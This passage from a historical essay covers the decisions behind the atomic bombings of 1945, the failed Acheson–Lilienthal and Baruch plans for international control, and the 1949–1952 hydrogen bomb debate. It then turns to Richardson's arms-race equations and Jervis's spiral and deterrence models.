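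On 25 July the air force received an order to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August, and further bombs as the project staff made them ready. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August, nobody had to make another decision before the bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August.

### Attempts to force a discussion

Several people inside the project urged its leaders to consider the consequences before using the bomb. Some of the Chicago scientists discussed not even testing it, but the proposals that reached Washington were about diplomacy and how to use the bomb, and none involved abandoning it.

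Bohr began earliest, urging American and British officials during 1944 to consider sharing the technology openly with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as groundwork for international control. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, brought the idea to the attention of Roosevelt, who seemed sympathetic and wanted to know what Churchill thought. Churchill angrily rejected it when Bohr met him in London. Roosevelt and Churchill later recorded at Hyde Park that the suggestion of informing the world "is not accepted", and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

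Roosevelt and Churchill reached their agreement without much help from the people who ran the project. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, describes being called to the White House a few days later without knowing the subject. Roosevelt told him that Frankfurter had visited, very worried about how the bomb would be handled after the war, and that Roosevelt had apparently claimed not to know what Frankfurter meant. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), written the next day, Bush reported that neither he nor Groves saw much danger of Bohr being indiscreet. Even Stimson later had to ask the British for the text of the agreement, and Churchill sent him a photograph of it. Einstein, who had heard of Bohr's failure, proposed that the two of them write directly to leading scientists in the main countries. Bohr thought they should respect wartime security, and he let the idea drop.

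In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt arguing that the bomb would matter far more after the war than during it, and that it might leave the United States worse off. He warned that even without aircraft, an enemy could have agents smuggle bombs ashore along the country's long coastline and drive them into its cities. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt asking him to see Szilard, but the president died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Truman's staff sent Szilard to Byrnes instead. Szilard recalled that Byrnes was concerned about Soviet control of Poland, Romania and Hungary, and thought that an American bomb would make the Russians "more manageable". Rotblat reported hearing something similar from Groves, but both accounts were given later by men who opposed the policy.

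After Roosevelt's death, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy in war and peace. Its members included Bush, Conant and Byrnes, and it had a scientific panel of Robert Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron. On 1 June the committee agreed, on Byrnes's recommendation, that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible.

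The Franck Report is dated 11 June, ten days after that. James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, chaired the committee of seven at the Chicago laboratory that wrote it. Szilard was also a member. Compton had told his senior staff that the Interim Committee existed but apparently not what it would recommend. Franck's committee argued that an unannounced attack on Japan would cost the United States support throughout the world, set off an arms race and spoil the chance of an agreement to control such weapons. They proposed showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place. They wrote that whether to use it in the war was a problem of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency".

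Compton forwarded their report to Stimson with a covering note objecting that they had overlooked the lives early use of the bomb might save and the need to impress the world with what it could do. Byers considers the objection false and the note an attempt to weaken the report's effect. Compton also promised that the scientific panel would respond within days. He was a member of the panel, so he would help judge the report he had just criticised. On 16 June the panel reported that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

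In July Szilard turned to a petition. The final version, signed by about 70 scientists at Chicago, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard wanted many scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" with their moral opposition, and he sent a copy to Edward Teller to circulate at Los Alamos. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Edward Teller, 1986*, Teller said that he had found the petition "highly reasonable". In 1945, however, he had replied to Szilard that combat use might even be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. The petition reached Stimson's office on 1 August, a week after the air force received the order to use the bomb, and Truman probably never saw it.

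Bohr failed because the two leaders he approached wanted to keep the bomb secret. The Chicago scientists gave their advice too late, partly because they did not know when the government would make its decisions or who would make them. An official who disliked their advice could avoid answering it by letting it move slowly through the proper channels.

### The case for carrying on

Japan was still fighting. In June 1945 the battle for Okinawa was only just ending, and the United States planned to invade the Japanese home islands on 1 November, expecting heavy losses. Françoise Ulam, whose husband was a mathematician at Los Alamos, had mixed feelings about the test but hoped it would succeed because it would help to end the war. People who thought as she did still had a good reason to continue and were not just working out of habit. The bomb might save thousands of lives, and it would have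 been strange to abandon it because it had been designed with Germany in mind.

The leaders had discussed Japanese targets since 1943, so they did not drift into using the bomb. Stimson wrote after the war that he had never heard a responsible official suggest that it should not be used. Because both sides were already bombing cities, the leaders would have needed a special reason not to use it.

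The physics had been in print since 1939, so stopping the project would not have made the knowledge disappear. The scientists at Wilson's meeting thought it obvious that if the Americans could build a bomb, anyone could, and Franck's colleagues believed the same. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, was already passing the design to the Soviet Union. Closing Los Alamos in 1945 would have given up some of the American lead over the Soviets without preventing other countries from building the bomb.

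These are good arguments for finishing the bomb, but weaker ones for finishing it by 16 July or using it in the first week of August. The knowledge would have spread at much the same rate if the test had come in September. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, so the United States had time to try a demonstration or make its terms clearer. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, without the bomb, an invasion or Soviet entry into the war. Historians still dispute that judgement, and it was not available to anyone in July 1945. Delay would also have had consequences, since soldiers and civilians were dying across Asia every week. A careful government might have weighed all this and gone ahead in August anyway, but the records from that summer contain rather little evidence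 of such deliberation.

### Was there a decision to use the bomb?

The historian Barton Bernstein argues that Truman inherited from Roosevelt the assumption, shared by both presidents' advisers, that the bomb was a legitimate weapon and would be used when it was ready. In his view, they did not consider and reject alternatives, because they were not looking for a way to avoid using it. Wellerstein also doubts that there was any single decision. He sees a series of smaller ones about targets and timing, most of which had already been made when they reached Truman, if they reached him at all. Groves said much the same in his memoirs, where he called Truman's part a decision not to interfere. Other historians do identify a specific moment, and Byers reports the view that Truman made up his mind on 1 June, after Byrnes brought him the Interim Committee's advice. Even if he did, he was approving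 the only course his advisers had presented.

Truman intervened twice. He backed Stimson in removing Kyoto, the old capital, from the target list. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval, and the atomic bombing stopped. So the United States had not, in the strict sense, lost control of the programme's pace. It had no competitor to fear that summer, and its president could halt the programme's most important activity with an order, but nobody with that power had wanted to do so before 10 August.

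Documents from the time support much of the momentum argument as it applies to officials. Groves worried about reputations, the test had to meet a diplomatic date, and the protests arrived after the decisions they were meant to influence. But the same documents show that the project still had a wartime purpose, so historians cannot tell whether money and reputation alone would have been enough to see it completed.

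The claim that the scientists carried on because they were caught up in the work depends almost entirely on what they said decades later. Wilson told documentary makers that it was as if he and his colleagues had been programmed, and "we as automatons were doing it". After Hiroshima, he may have found that easier to live with than the memory of hearing Oppenheimer's argument at a meeting and agreeing with it. Still, Feynman plainly blamed himself, and his account matches Wilson's and Frank Oppenheimer's closely enough to take seriously as a description of how the work felt. These accounts don't fully explain why Los Alamos kept going, because Wilson's group did discuss stopping and found a reason not to.

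## The failed plan for international control and the hydrogen bomb decision, 1945–1955

Truman could order a halt to the atomic bombing of Japan, but he could not stop other countries from building their own bombs. Gosling records that Bush and Conant had warned in September 1944 that rivals could catch up with the United States and Britain within three or four years. Bohr's wartime idea of international control, which Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected, became American policy within months of the war's end. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on the new weapons. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

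Byrnes, by then secretary of state, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position. Bush, Conant and Groves sat on it. The committee gave the main work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, Robert Oppenheimer and three company executives. Seven weeks later they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants wanted governments to have a workable plan before the arms race "attains such momentum that it cannot be stopped".

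### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants began with the plan most people had in mind, in which nations would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check. They unanimously abandoned it because uranium for power stations and bombs comes from the same mines and passes through much the same plants. A nation could therefore get most of the way to a weapon without breaking any rule, and an inspector at a lawful plant would have to find out what its operators intended to do with the product.

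Inspection also posed severe practical difficulties. A single plant of one type used to separate uranium-235 would need about 300 inspectors to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would need to know as much as the engineers they watched, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that able people would take such dreary work. They also expected Americans to resent foreigners prying into their factories as much as people in other countries would.

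Their main objection was political. If every nation could develop its own atomic industry, each would suspect the others of preparing to cheat, and that suspicion would be a strong reason to start a secret programme. A promise not to build bombs would leave this security dilemma in place, so inspectors alone would have to reassure each nation that the others were not cheating.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

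Barnard and colleagues proposed transferring the dangerous work from nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, operate every plant that made plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Such control seemed feasible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium, which occurs in rich deposits only under special geological conditions. Nations and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and could run certain reactors under licence.

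Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If nations could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to track where the ore went. If only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and opening one would itself be a "red light". The same would apply to an unauthorised reactor. The Authority's engineers would do much of the inspecting in the course of their work, and would hear of new methods early because they would be developing them.

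A government could still seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not expect a token United Nations guard to prevent it. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country had a decisive share. Other countries would recognize a seizure as a breakout, a sudden attempt to build a forbidden weapon. They could then take over the plants on their own soil, so that all would start the new race at about the same time.

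In the stag hunt described earlier, this arrangement raises the payoff for holding back while the other side races. If that payoff rises from 1 to 1.5 and the others stay the same, A needs only a one-third chance that B will hold back, instead of one-half, to make holding back worthwhile.

The length of the warning would depend on the type of plant. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but a country that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants expected a delay of two or three years if a country diverted fuel from a licensed power reactor, because that fuel would be "denatured", meaning mixed with something that made it unfit for weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say that denaturing is not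 technically possible. That claim is too strong for uranium, which engineers do dilute for reactor fuel, but plutonium has no equally good denaturant. The distinction between safe and dangerous reactors was therefore less reliable than the consultants believed.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. Baruch's speech to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), kept the Authority and the distribution of its plants. The consultants had relied mainly on warning, but Baruch also wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment." Under his plan, the five permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country might have a bomb perhaps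 a year after seizing a plant.

Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was a distraction, and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, publicly attacked Baruch's position. Wallace pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe find that his plan also made two other important changes, leaving more mining and refining to private industry and insisting on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step.

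Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a much simpler proposal. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time, nations would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and, within six, pass laws to punish violations. Gromyko also insisted on keeping the veto. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he told a committee of the commission that inspection could not guarantee peace and that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance.

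The two governments disagreed most sharply about who should go first. Only the United States had bombs, so under Gromyko's proposal it would have disarmed within months in return for promises it could not check. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign geologists while the United States went on making bombs. Acheson's committee stated that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. The consultants noted that if the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have its plants and be in a favourable position.

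Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its uranium reserves, and the United States asked to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. The Soviets also had a military concern, since a survey of their mines and plants would have doubled as a list of targets. The Americans had sent most of their wartime army home, while Soviet troops remained in the middle of Europe. They refused to give up the atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to a history of the project by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Serious negotiation was also a risk for the United States. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed to discuss the plan might save a capable rival up to a year.

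Neither country slowed its programme during the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. The Soviet position softened a little that autumn, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet side seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway, who describes cables about the talks in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, cautions that Stalin's close attention to them does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

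At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council. The talks continued without result until November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972).

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, adding that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This leaves it unclear whether Stalin wanted the bomb under any conditions or simply did not believe in American restraint. Better verification might have helped only in the second case. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. One is that, however the plan was drafted, inspection thorough enough to reassure the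 Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to what its leaders saw as a mortal danger. The American government had also lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and was negotiating for propaganda.

Many officials in Washington were not very worried about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. He underestimated the Soviets by assuming that their engineers could not do what American engineers had done, whereas Compton had overestimated a rival in 1942 by assuming that its scientists were doing the same work as his own.

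### The Soviet test and the advisers' report

The American monopoly ended on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb with a yield equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT. Bush and Conant's estimate of the lead had been about right. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

Some physicists and officials wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It uses the heat from an atomic bomb, which splits heavy nuclei, to fuse light nuclei such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists at Los Alamos called this weapon the "Super" and had discussed it since the war. Edward Teller, its most persistent advocate, had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if such a bomb was possible, nobody could do more than delay it by some years.

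The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that now ran the American programme, chaired by Lilienthal, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, and none endorsed the idea. They gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years, but thought they could be sure of a design only by exploding it. Once the reaction could be started, adding cheap deuterium would make the explosion as large as anyone wanted. They expected a bomb with some hundreds of times the effect of existing ones, which could not be used on military targets alone.

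They objected to the hydrogen bomb but did not ask for an end to the arms race. In the same report, they urged the commission to study how to produce more material for atomic bombs and to intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They gave their reasons for opposing the hydrogen bomb in two annexes.

Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed the majority annex. They wanted the United States to renounce the Super without conditions, because it might become "a weapon of genocide" and its dangers wholly outweighed any military advantage. They did not think an American programme would deter the Soviets from starting one. If the Soviet Union used such a bomb, they argued, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought American restraint could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

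Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who signed the minority annex, used stronger language but proposed a less absolute policy. They called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to say that starting to develop it would be wrong, and at the same time to invite other nations to join a pledge not to proceed. They argued that even without inspectors, existing instruments would very probably detect another power's test.

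This avoided a difficulty that had helped to defeat the 1946 plan. Nobody would have to enter Soviet territory, because a forbidden test could be detected from outside. A dishonest government could still do calculations and build parts in secret, but it could not know that its bomb worked without a test that would expose it. American atomic bombs would provide protection in the meantime.

The Atomic Energy Commission was divided over the hydrogen bomb. According to its memorandum to Truman, sent by Lilienthal (1949), in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, three commissioners opposed the bomb, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss favoured approaching Moscow in secret first and going ahead if that failed. All five accepted that the Soviets could probably build the bomb about as quickly as the Americans. They also agreed that by 1956 the hydrogen bomb might not allow the United States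 to destroy much more territory than it could with improved atomic bombs.

One of the three opponents, the physicist Henry Smyth, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He wanted an early review if new talks failed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake Western Europe's confidence. He also thought it would be a mistake to give up a weapon before anyone had properly studied its military value.

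### The case for the hydrogen bomb

Teller and Ernest Lawrence had begun to lobby in Washington for the hydrogen bomb weeks before the advisers met. Lawrence offered to help build reactors to supply tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the bomb was expected to need. His Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez, who travelled with him, wrote in his diary that the Russians might be working hard on the bomb and could get there first. He thought the only thing to do was to get there before them and hope that the bomb turned out to be impossible.

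Strauss, a banker and former naval officer, wrote to Truman in November that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up the weapon on moral grounds. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, warned, as quoted earlier, that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

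The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were more measured. At first they asked only for enough work to find out whether the bomb was feasible, not for a crash programme. But they considered it intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. They expected other nations to read unilateral renunciation as weakness, and in January 1950 they called it "foolhardy altruism".

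These arguments were strongest against the majority annex. Acheson, now secretary of state, listened to Oppenheimer and then asked an aide how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example". Fermi and Rabi's proposal was harder to dismiss in this way, because they wanted to ask the Soviets for a promise and had a way to catch them if they broke it. It was also close to the first half of what Dean and Strauss recommended. So some people on both sides supported asking Moscow before committing the country to the bomb.

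Truman referred the question of whether to develop the hydrogen bomb to Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defence, Louis Johnson, without approaching Moscow. They brought him their recommendation in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal had signed it but explained his doubts about relying so heavily on atomic weapons. By one participant's account, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said that in that case there was no choice. That day he announced that he had directed the Atomic Energy Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb.

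His question about Soviet ability was reasonable, but nobody in the room knew whether the Soviet Union had a hydrogen bomb programme or how its leaders would respond to an offer. Within days the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had attended wartime discussions of the Super and had since confessed to spying. On 10 March Truman declared the project a matter of the highest urgency and ordered preparations for production, although the weapon's designers did not yet know how to build it.

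### The 1951 idea and "technically sweet"

In the early design, known as the Super, an atomic bomb would heat one end of a mass of liquid deuterium, and the reaction would spread through the rest like a flame. Calculations by the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett in 1950 showed that igniting the deuterium would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed. Reactors used to make tritium could otherwise produce plutonium, so building each Super would mean giving up many atomic bombs. Further work by Ulam and Fermi suggested that the flame would go out even if it were lit, because the fuel would lose energy faster than the reaction released it. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, places these difficulties in the autumn of 1950 and the new hopes for a hydrogen bomb in the spring of 1951.

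The change came from an idea that Ulam and Teller developed between January and March 1951, which was to use the energy of an atomic bomb to squeeze the fusion fuel to a high density before it ignited. Dense fuel reacts much faster, so it can release a great deal of energy before it cools or flies apart. When the advisers and leading weapon designers met at Princeton in June, Oppenheimer and others who had opposed the programme now supported it.

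Oppenheimer explained this change in April 1954, at a hearing that ended with the loss of his security clearance. The charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet," he testified, "you go ahead and do it". He said people argued about what to do with it only after they had succeeded, and that the atomic bomb had been the same. He later testified that the 1949 programme was a "tortured thing" that made little technical sense, so one could also argue against wanting it. The 1951 design, he said, was so sweet that one could no longer argue about that.

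Oppenheimer made the first remark while defending himself against the suggestion that he had obstructed the programme out of disloyalty, and a purely technical explanation for his change of mind was useful to him. This makes the remark less straightforward as a confession that scientists cannot resist an elegant problem, which is how writers often quote it. His questioner, Roger Robb, pressed him on the sentence in the majority annex that "a super bomb should never be produced". In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer conceded that this meant opposing the programme itself, not just a crash effort. That objection had nothing to do with tritium, so the new design did not answer it. The commentary in Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* gives another reason for his reversal, that he had come to think a Soviet bomb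 inevitable.

Both explanations are probably partly true. If Americans could find a feasible design, Soviet physicists could too, so the discovery that made the work attractive also made it seem more urgent. Other scientists had already returned to the work for reasons unrelated to its elegance. Hans Bethe, who had refused to join in 1949, took part after the Korean War began in June 1950, partly because he hoped to prove that the bomb could not be made. Fermi had worked on the calculations despite the annex he had signed. At the same 1954 hearing, he still said that his view in 1949 had been that one should "outlaw the thing before it was born" (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, edited by Polenberg, 2002).

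The advisers had weakened their position by arguing both that the Super was wrong and that it might not work, because much of their influence depended on the second claim. When the technical objection disappeared, the moral one was unchanged, but the government had already overruled it and few people who shared it wanted to argue the case again.

### The proposal to postpone the first test

The one serious attempt to reopen the question came in 1952. Acheson had appointed a disarmament panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, that included Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency. The first full test of the new design was due on 1 November, three days before the presidential election. Bush thought it improper to commit the next president to such a step and also saw a last chance for an agreement.

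The panel recommended postponing the test and considering an approach to the Soviet Union about a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Like Fermi and Rabi, its members relied on detecting violations from a distance. Bush later said that a test ban was the only type of agreement he thought possible with Russia at the time, because a violation would be known at once. If neither side tested, the Americans would keep their large lead in atomic bombs. If the United States tested first, it would show that such a bomb worked and scatter debris from which Soviet scientists might learn how. A ban after that would also mean asking the Soviets to accept permanent inferiority.

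The weapon designers had ships, aircraft and thousands of people in the Pacific, and postponing the test could set them back by months if they missed the good weather. Officials also feared that the Soviets would use the talks to catch up, since they could calculate and build while both sides waited. At a meeting on 9 October, the secretary of defence, Robert Lovett, said the idea should be put out of mind and any papers on it destroyed. Truman let it be known that he would not mind a delay for technical reasons until after the election, but he would not order one, and the test took place on schedule.

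Each side's first large tests soon followed. A megaton equals a million tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 0.015 megatons.

| Date | Country | Yield | Device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 megatons | First full test of the 1951 idea; far too large and heavy to be a practical weapon |
| 16 November 1952 | United States | 0.5 megatons | Very large atomic bomb, with no fusion stage |
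| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | About 0.4 megatons | Bomb containing some fusion fuel, but with most of its energy from fission |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb of a deliverable type; more than twice the predicted yield |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 megatons | First Soviet bomb based on compression, dropped from an aircraft |

The Soviet Union was nine months or three years behind, depending on which of its tests one counts as its first hydrogen bomb. The 1953 bomb used fusion and an aircraft could carry it, but its design lacked the unlimited scalability that had alarmed the advisers in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe count the bomb of November 1955 as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

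### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, argued in his 1975 article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee Truman overruled had been basically right. His argument does not depend on the Soviets having been trustworthy. If the United States had renounced the Super in 1950 and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway, the Soviet test of August 1953 would have ended American restraint. But the bomb tested that day was slightly less powerful than the atomic bomb the Americans could already build, so the United States would have had time to develop a true hydrogen bomb before the Soviets could gain anything from theirs.

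The Americans took 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to the test of November 1952. If they had started from the same point after the Soviet test of August 1953, they would have finished in roughly May 1956, about six months after the Soviet success of November 1955. In those six months, the United States would have had more than 2,000 atomic warheads, compared with perhaps 200 for the Soviets, and many more bombers able to reach their targets. That does not look like the catastrophe McMahon predicted. The Soviets might also have been slower without an American example to spur them on.

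York's calculation makes waiting look like an acceptable risk, but Truman would still have been taking a risk, and without York's hindsight. In January 1950 nobody knew that an atomic bomb could reach half a megaton or that the Soviets would take until 1955 to develop a hydrogen bomb. The majority annex doubted that they would have one within ten years, and they needed six. Nobody could have predicted when American physicists would have the idea they had in 1951, either. If it had taken them two years longer, the Soviet lead would have lasted two and a half years, while American allies watched.

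Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs, published in 1990, that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from developing it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have tried to exploit it either way. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and was not privy to Stalin's thinking, so this is an informed judgement about men he had worked under. But he had no motive to excuse the American programme, and he had come to regret the arms race.

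The timing of Soviet research supports him. Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), based on Russian interviews and documents, shows that Soviet physicists were studying fusion weapons by 1946. Sakharov joined a group assigned to work on them in June 1948, more than a year before the American advisers met. Holloway, too, thinks it very unlikely that Stalin would have responded to American restraint by holding back himself.

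Still, American work influenced the Soviet programme. From 1945, Fuchs and others told Moscow about the Super, which helped start Soviet interest in it. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, the Soviet government formally ordered the building of a hydrogen bomb. The Americans may have sped up a programme that they could not have stopped. Soviet scientists probably learned little from the fallout of the 1952 American test. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the explosion, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain by mistake.

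Sakharov and York can both be right. Stalin would probably have pressed on, so the majority's hope of leading by example was misplaced, but the United States could probably have waited for proof of a Soviet programme without serious danger. For the same reason, the pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed would have carried little risk. If Stalin had refused it, or accepted and then tested a bomb, the Americans would have known they could not rely on Soviet restraint and could have resumed work while holding a large atomic arsenal.

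The case for the 1952 test ban is somewhat better, because Stalin died unexpectedly on 5 March 1953, four months after the American test and five months before the Soviet one. Sakharov's judgement concerned Stalin and Beria, and Beria was under arrest by the end of June. In March 1954 the new premier, Georgi Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would mean the end of civilisation, although his colleagues soon made him retract it. The new leaders had inherited a bomb that was nearly ready, and they might well have insisted on testing it. But if the Americans had postponed their test into 1953, they could have proposed the ban to a different Soviet government before either side had exploded a hydrogen bomb.

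## Theories of arms races and their test on missiles, 1957–1979

In 1949 and 1952, American officials had to guess how the Soviet Union would respond if the United States held back. A general account of how one country's arms depend on another's already existed, but few people had read it. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began work on it while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War and published it in 1919. According to *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020), most scholars discovered his research on conflict only after two posthumous books appeared in 1960. His equations expressed a common view of what had caused the First World War. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, thought that arms on one side had forced the other to arm, and that great armaments led inevitably to war.

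### Richardson's equations

Let x be A's level of arms and y be B's. Then dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change.

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In Richardson's model, nation A arms faster the more arms nation B has (ky). It arms more slowly the more it already has (−ax), because arms are a burden, an effect he called fatigue. The constant g represents grievances, which would make A arm even if B had nothing. For B, the corresponding terms are lx, −by and h.

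The levels stop changing when both rates are zero, so that ax = ky + g and by = lx + h. These equations have a single solution, the equilibrium x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). Whether the two countries settle there depends on how strongly they react to each other. If A acquires one unit more than its equilibrium level, B will eventually add l/b units in response, and A will answer those with kl/ab units. The responses shrink and the disturbance dies away if ab is greater than kl, but they keep growing if ab is less than kl.

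Calculus gives the same condition. If u and v are the two countries' distances from equilibrium, the grievances cancel out, leaving du/dt = kv − au and dv/dt = lu − bv. The solutions combine two terms that grow or shrink as e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two values of λ are real, add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. When ab > kl, both values are negative, so both terms shrink. When ab < kl, one value is positive, so its term grows and the race runs away.

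For a stable example, let a and b be 2, k and l be 1, and both grievances be 10. Then ab is 4, kl is 1, and the equilibrium is 10 units each. Swapping the strengths of fatigue and reaction, so that a and b are 1 and k and l are 2, produces a runaway race. If both countries start with nothing, each of them will have:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable (ab = 4, kl = 1) | 6.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
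| Runaway (ab = 1, kl = 4) | 17 | 64 | 191 |

Grievances can also be negative, representing goodwill. If both are −10 in the runaway example, the two countries have an unstable balance at 10 units each. If they start at 11 each, they arm without limit, while if they start at 9 each, they disarm completely in a little over two years. As in the stag hunt, the same two countries can reach either of two very different outcomes.

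Adding a third country can turn a stable rivalry into a runaway one. If each country's fatigue is 1 and its reaction to each rival is 0.6, any two of them are stable, because 0.6 × 0.6 is less than 1. But with all three, each country reacts to two rivals with a combined strength of 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue.

### What the budgets before 1914 prove

Richardson compared his equations with the military spending of Europe's two opposing alliances between 1908 and 1914. Their budgets grew exponentially, as in the runaway case, and he took this as support for his model.

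Other processes can produce the same curve. When two sides are alike, x equals y and the equation reduces to dx/dt = (k − a)x + g, so k and a affect the result only through their difference. In the runaway example that difference is 1. A country that reacts strongly to its rival (k = 2) and tires of its own spending (a = 1) therefore arms at the same rate as one that ignores its rival (k = 0) and whose armed forces use each budget increase to win another (a = −1). A researcher cannot tell from budgets alone which kind of country produced them. Smith adds that both countries might be responding to a third.

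Later researchers looked for direct evidence that one country's spending responds to another's. They had to choose a measure of arms, an exchange rate and a delay between action and reaction, and their results often depended on those choices. Smith concludes that there is limited evidence of any stable relationship of the kind Richardson described. Spending by India and Pakistan came closest to fitting this pattern between 1962 and 1997, but the relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear.

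Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", so they are more useful as a picture of losing control over the pace of an arms race than as a forecast. They don't explain why governments might react so strongly to each other, which Jervis tried to do.

### Jervis's two models of conflict

Jervis describes two opposite mistakes that can lead to war. In his spiral model, two states whose differences could be settled each mistake the other's precautions for hostility. Each responds with threats, which seem to confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their concessions encourage it to demand more. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis associates the spiral with the First World War and the failure of deterrence with the Second, but he warns that neither war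 fits its model closely.

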